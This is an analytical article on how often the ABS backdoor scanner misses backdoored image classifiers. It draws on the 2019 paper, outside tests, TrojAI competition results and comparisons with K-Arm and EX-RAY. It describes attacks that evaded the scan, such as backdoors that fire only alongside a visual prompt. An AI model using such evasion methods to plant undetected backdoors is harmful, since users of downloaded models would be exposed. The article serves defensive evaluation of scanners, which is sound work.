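The 2019 paper doesn't report how many models ABS flagged as backdoored, but its scores allow an estimate. If every model had the score published for its group, the 88% threshold would miss one of the 177 backdoored models and flag none of the clean ones. But most of the published scores cover three models each. If they are averages, a score of 90% could come from two models at 100% and one at 70%. Seven of the scores are low enough that each could include one model below the threshold, so the threshold would miss between one and eight backdoored models, or 0.6% to 4.5%.

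### What "detection rate" means in the 2019 paper

Liu and colleagues state in their summary that ABS has a detection rate of over 90% in most cases. In their comparison with Neural Cleanse, they calculate this rate by averaging the REASR scores of the backdoored models. The rate therefore measures the share of test pictures that the reconstructed triggers redirected, not the share of models that the scan flagged.

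The average score and the detection rate can differ a lot. The three backdoored traffic-sign detectors scored 97%, 77% and 98%, an average of 91%. With the 88% threshold, ABS would detect two of the three, a detection rate of 67%. If all three had scored 85%, the average would fall only to 85%, but ABS would detect none of them.

The comparison also gives the detectors a rate of 100%, which does not match the average of their separate scores.

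### Six misses out of six in 2026

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent test of ABS in *BADBONE*, which attacks a technique called visual prompt learning. A user of this technique downloads a large network and, without changing its weights, trains a border of pixels, called the prompt, that makes the network perform a new task. For example, with the right border around each picture, a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories can sort CIFAR-10 pictures into that dataset's ten categories.

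The attacker plants the backdoor in the network before the user downloads it. The attacker alternates between learning a prompt, as the user would, and training the network on pictures with both the prompt and the trigger, so the backdoor works only when both are present. On ImageNet pictures with the trigger but no prompt, one backdoored network chose the target label 0.10% of the time, the same as a clean network.

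In a test on six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, ABS classified all six as clean when run with the 50 images that come with the released code. Neural Cleanse also classified all six as clean.

Six models are too few for a precise miss rate. The 95% confidence interval for six misses out of six runs from about 54% to 100%. The lower end is the miss rate at which six misses in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

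0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025

Even this range assumes that the six results are independent, although all the models share one dataset and one method of attack.

ABS looks for backdoors that send every picture with the trigger to a single target label. Only three of the six backdoors do this, and their target is "automobile". The other three move each picture to the next class in the list. For the first three alone, the interval runs from about 29% to 100%.

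The trigger's size cannot explain the misses, because it covered only 0.2% of the picture (a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on 224 by 224). Yang, Wen and colleagues argue that most defences fail because the backdoor is inactive without the prompt, but this is not convincing either, since they write that they scanned the models with the prompt in place.

A simpler possibility is that the program did not work properly on these networks. Liu warns that the released code may not support some network structures. The researchers report no ABS scan of an ordinary backdoor in the same networks, a test that would have shown whether the program could detect anything there. They also report no ABS results for clean models.

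### A working backdoor is not the same as a missed one

Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, present an attack that places a partly transparent trigger on the pixels that most affect the network's answer, and improves the trigger and the network in turn. They used ABS to find suspect neurons and switched them off. The attack success rate (ASR) was still between 93.88% and 99.03% on six datasets, and they concluded that the attack bypasses ABS.

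These percentages are shares of pictures, while a miss rate is the share of backdoored models that a scan fails to flag. ABS could have flagged all six models and still left the ASR this high. A backdoored model often has several neurons that can each set off the backdoor, so switching off the ones ABS found may leave others that work. The result is evidence that ABS is a poor tool for repairing these models, but the paper doesn't report whether ABS flagged each one, which is needed to calculate a miss rate.

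It is also unclear how much switching off the neurons weakened the attack, because Gong and colleagues do not report the same models' attack success rate beforehand, and their figures for undefended models vary. For one set of flower pictures, the rate is 83% in one comparison and 99% in another.

### Tests by other researchers

The table lists tests by researchers outside the team that developed ABS. It leaves out the sunset attack, because three of the four people behind it had also worked on ABS.

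| Test | Version of ABS | Models | Attack | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and Garg, 2020 | Executable file for CIFAR-10 | 1 | Two patterns needed together | Verdict | Missed |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2022 | Adapted from the released code | 16 combinations of network, dataset and training method | White patches, some with limited weight changes | REASR above 88% | 12 missed |
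| *Sneaky Spikes*, 2023 | Adapted to spiking networks | Clean and backdoored | Triggers in event-camera recordings | Verdict and target label | Flagged both kinds, with the wrong target |
| Dhonthi and colleagues, 2023 | Source code with a longer candidate list | 35 combinations of trigger and network | Patches on traffic signs | Whether any neuron gave a working trigger | None found in 7 |
| Gong and colleagues, 2024 | Used to switch off neurons | Models for six datasets | Partly transparent trigger | ASR afterwards | 93.88% to 99.03% |
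| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Adapted to spiking networks | 90 backdoored | Triggers in event-camera recordings | Verdict | All missed |
| Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026 | Released code with 50 images | 6 | Trigger and prompt needed together | Verdict | All missed |

Only three of these tests include verdicts on ordinary image classifiers. Together they cover 23 models or combinations, and ABS missed 19 of them. The four it detected were all trained on sets in which half the pictures were poisoned.

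There are so few tests partly because the available software is limited. In 2020, Veldanda and Garg could run ABS on only one of the nine attacks they studied. The Keras version that Liu later released still works only on CIFAR-10, and it requires Python 2, which its developers stopped supporting in January 2020. Anyone who wants to test another dataset has to rewrite part of the program, and a mistake in the new code can look like a weakness of the method.

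### Thousands of models from the TrojAI competition

The TrojAI competition provides much larger samples. In each round, the organisers published a set of training models and identified the backdoored ones. They kept a second set on their own server, where they ran the scanners that teams submitted. The teams did not know which of these test models were backdoored, so they could not tune their scanners to the answers.

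In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran ABS on the first four rounds to compare it with their own scanner, K-Arm. Yingqi Liu is the first author of the ABS paper and a joint first author of this one, so the comparison is not independent, but poor results for ABS are unlikely to be due to inexperience with it.

The comparison on the training sets covers 3,231 models, including all the clean ones and those whose trigger is a coloured polygon. It leaves out models with filter triggers because some of the other scanners did not support them. The table shows the results next to the accuracy of a program that labels every model clean.

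| Round | Accuracy if every model is called clean | Accuracy of ABS | ROC score of ABS | Accuracy of K-Arm | ROC score of K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 50% | 67% | 0.70 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 67% | 62% | 0.57 | 89% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 67% | 71% | 0.56 | 91% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 78% | 79% | 0.55 | 89% | 0.89 |

The ROC score is the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scanner gets 1.

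The accuracy of ABS rises from round 2 to round 4 mostly because the share of clean models rises. Leaving out the models with filter triggers while keeping all the clean ones raised that share from about half to between two thirds and four fifths. In round 2, ABS was less accurate than a program that calls every model clean. Its ROC scores fall slightly from round to round and, after round 1, are close to what guessing would get.

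On the organisers' server, with filter triggers included, ABS had ROC scores of 0.70, 0.53, 0.56 and 0.48 in rounds 1 to 4. The competition ranked scanners by cross-entropy loss. Each scanner gives a probability that a model is backdoored, and the loss grows as it gives the wrong answer a higher probability. Answering 50% for every model gives a loss of 0.69. ABS had a loss of 0.64 in round 1, but its losses in the next three rounds were 0.76, 0.84 and 0.87, all worse than answering 50% every time. K-Arm's losses were between 0.29 and 0.35.

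### Why ABS did so badly on these models

Shen and colleagues attribute the misses to the step that chooses which neurons to examine. In one backdoored model from round 1, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th. ABS built triggers for the top ten neurons and did not find the backdoor. Examining the top 40, which was enough for the adaptive attacks in the 2019 paper, would also have missed it.

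K-Arm tries to avoid an early choice of this kind. It borrows an idea from gambling machines, where a player must decide which of several arms to keep pulling. Here each arm is a possible backdoor: either a target label for all pictures, or a pair of labels in which the trigger turns one into the other. A model with N labels has N arms of the first kind and N × (N − 1) of the second:

number of arms = N + N × (N − 1) = N²

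For a model with 23 labels, K-Arm starts with 529 arms. It first discards labels that rarely score highly on the benign images, then spends a short time building a trigger for each remaining arm. It then repeatedly picks the arm whose trigger is small or has been shrinking fastest, and refines that trigger a little more. In 30% of the rounds it picks an arm at random, so it can still return to a target label whose trigger shrinks slowly at first. If the smallest trigger at the end covers fewer than 300 pixels, K-Arm reports a backdoor.

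K-Arm also checks whether a trigger works in both directions. A small pattern can turn either of two naturally similar classes into the other, while an attacker's trigger usually works in only one direction. This check raised accuracy in rounds 2 to 4 from about 78% to about 89%.

K-Arm misses backdoors too. Shen and colleagues followed 100 randomly chosen backdoored models from each round, and in about 10% of them the target label never had the smallest trigger.

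ABS did much better on ImageNet in the same study, correctly classifying all 13 backdoored and all seven clean models. The 95% interval for its miss rate there runs from 0% to about 25%. Seven of the backdoors came from the 2018 attack that ties the target label to a few selected neurons, which suits a scan that looks for such neurons. The other six worked on one class only. For these, ABS took about four and a half days per model, while K-Arm took about an hour.

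### Two miss rates for the same models

Shen and colleagues report accuracy and ROC scores, but not how many backdoors ABS missed. The number can be estimated if the ROC scores come from yes-or-no verdicts. In that case:

ROC score = (detection rate + share of clean models passed) / 2

accuracy = b × detection rate + (1 − b) × share of clean models passed

Here b is the share of models that have a backdoor. In round 2 it is one third, so the two equations give a detection rate of about 42%, which means ABS would have missed about 58% of the backdoors. In rounds 3 and 4 the equations give detection rates of about 11% and 12%. ABS would then have missed almost 90% of the backdoors in those rounds, while flagging very few clean models.

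These estimates are rough because the scanners may have given graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In round 1, where about half of the models had a backdoor, the equations imply that the accuracy and the ROC score should be nearly equal, but the accuracy was 67% and the ROC score was 0.70.

*EX-RAY*, which largely the same team published in the same year, gives very different figures. In it, ABS missed only 8%, 7% and 4% of the polygon backdoors in rounds 2, 3 and 4. The models appear to be the same, since the *EX-RAY* counts for these rounds total 2,231, and adding 1,000 for round 1 gives the 3,231 in the K-Arm comparison.

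| Round | Missed, estimated from the K-Arm comparison | Missed in *EX-RAY* | Clean models flagged, estimated from the K-Arm comparison | Clean models flagged in *EX-RAY* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 8% | 28% | 39% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | About 0% | 41% |
| 4 | 88% | 4% | 2% | 70% |

The settings most likely explain the difference. The *EX-RAY* tests used generous limits on trigger size. For the K-Arm comparison, the researchers limited ABS to ten candidate neurons but did not specify the trigger size or which version of the code they ran. The competition version differs from the 2019 method, so neither set of results necessarily applies to the 2019 method.

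Accuracy alone is misleading for these two scans. In round 4, ABS was right about 79% of the models in the K-Arm comparison but probably found fewer than 20 backdoors. In *EX-RAY*, it was right about 44% of the models but found 137 of the 143 backdoors.

In the TrojAI programme's final report, Reese and colleagues credit EX-RAY with improving the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%. The counts in *EX-RAY* give the same gain, measured in percentage points. The gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms, since adding EX-RAY increased the number of missed backdoors.

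### Why there is no single miss rate

A pooled miss rate for ordinary image classifiers would depend mainly on how many models each team happened to train. ABS missed one of 177 models in the 2019 evaluation, by the lowest estimate, and 19 of 23 in the three outside tests. Together that is 20 of 200, or 10%, which describes neither group. Adding another attack paper with 100 models could raise the pooled rate to as much as 40%.

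The choice of attacks biases reported miss rates in both directions. Researchers who propose a new attack want to show that it evades existing defences. If ABS detects an early version, they can change the attack until ABS misses it, or publish a different one. A high miss rate in such a paper shows that an attacker can evade the scan, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary attackers do. Researchers who propose a scan have the opposite incentive, and Liu and colleagues chose mostly patches of about the size their scan allowed.

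A fair estimate of the miss rate would need a fixed version of ABS, a threshold chosen in advance, and a sample of backdoors like those users might download. The TrojAI test sets best meet the first two conditions, because the organisers ran each submitted scanner on hidden models. But the organisers chose the mix of triggers, and nobody knows which triggers real attackers use.

### What the miss rate means for models that pass

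The effect of a miss rate also depends on how common backdoors are. If a user scans 1,000 downloaded models, 20 of which have a backdoor, and the scan flags 10% of the 980 clean ones, it passes the other 882 clean models.

If the scan detects 90% of the backdoors, it finds 18 and misses 2. Of the 884 models that pass, 0.2% have a backdoor, compared with 2% before the scan. If it detects only 20%, it flags 102 models but misses 16 backdoors, and 1.8% of the 898 models that pass have a backdoor, barely less than before the scan.

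The general formula is:

backdoored share of passed models = b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

Here b is the share of models with a backdoor before the scan, m is the miss rate, and f is the share of clean models that the scan flags. The table adds the two sets of round 4 results for polygon triggers, applied to the same 1,000 models.

| Scan | Backdoors missed | Clean models flagged | Models passed | Share of passed models with a backdoor |
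|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 10% of clean models flagged | 2 | 98 | 884 | 0.2% |
| 20% detection, 10% of clean models flagged | 16 | 98 | 898 | 1.8% |
| ABS in *EX-RAY* | About 1 | 690 | 291 | 0.3% |
| ABS in the K-Arm comparison (estimated) | About 18 | 20 | 978 | 1.8% |

With the *EX-RAY* settings, a model that passes is much less likely to have a backdoor than an unscanned one, but the user has to reject or investigate about seven of every ten models. With the settings in the K-Arm comparison, almost every model passes, and passing barely changes the risk of a backdoor.
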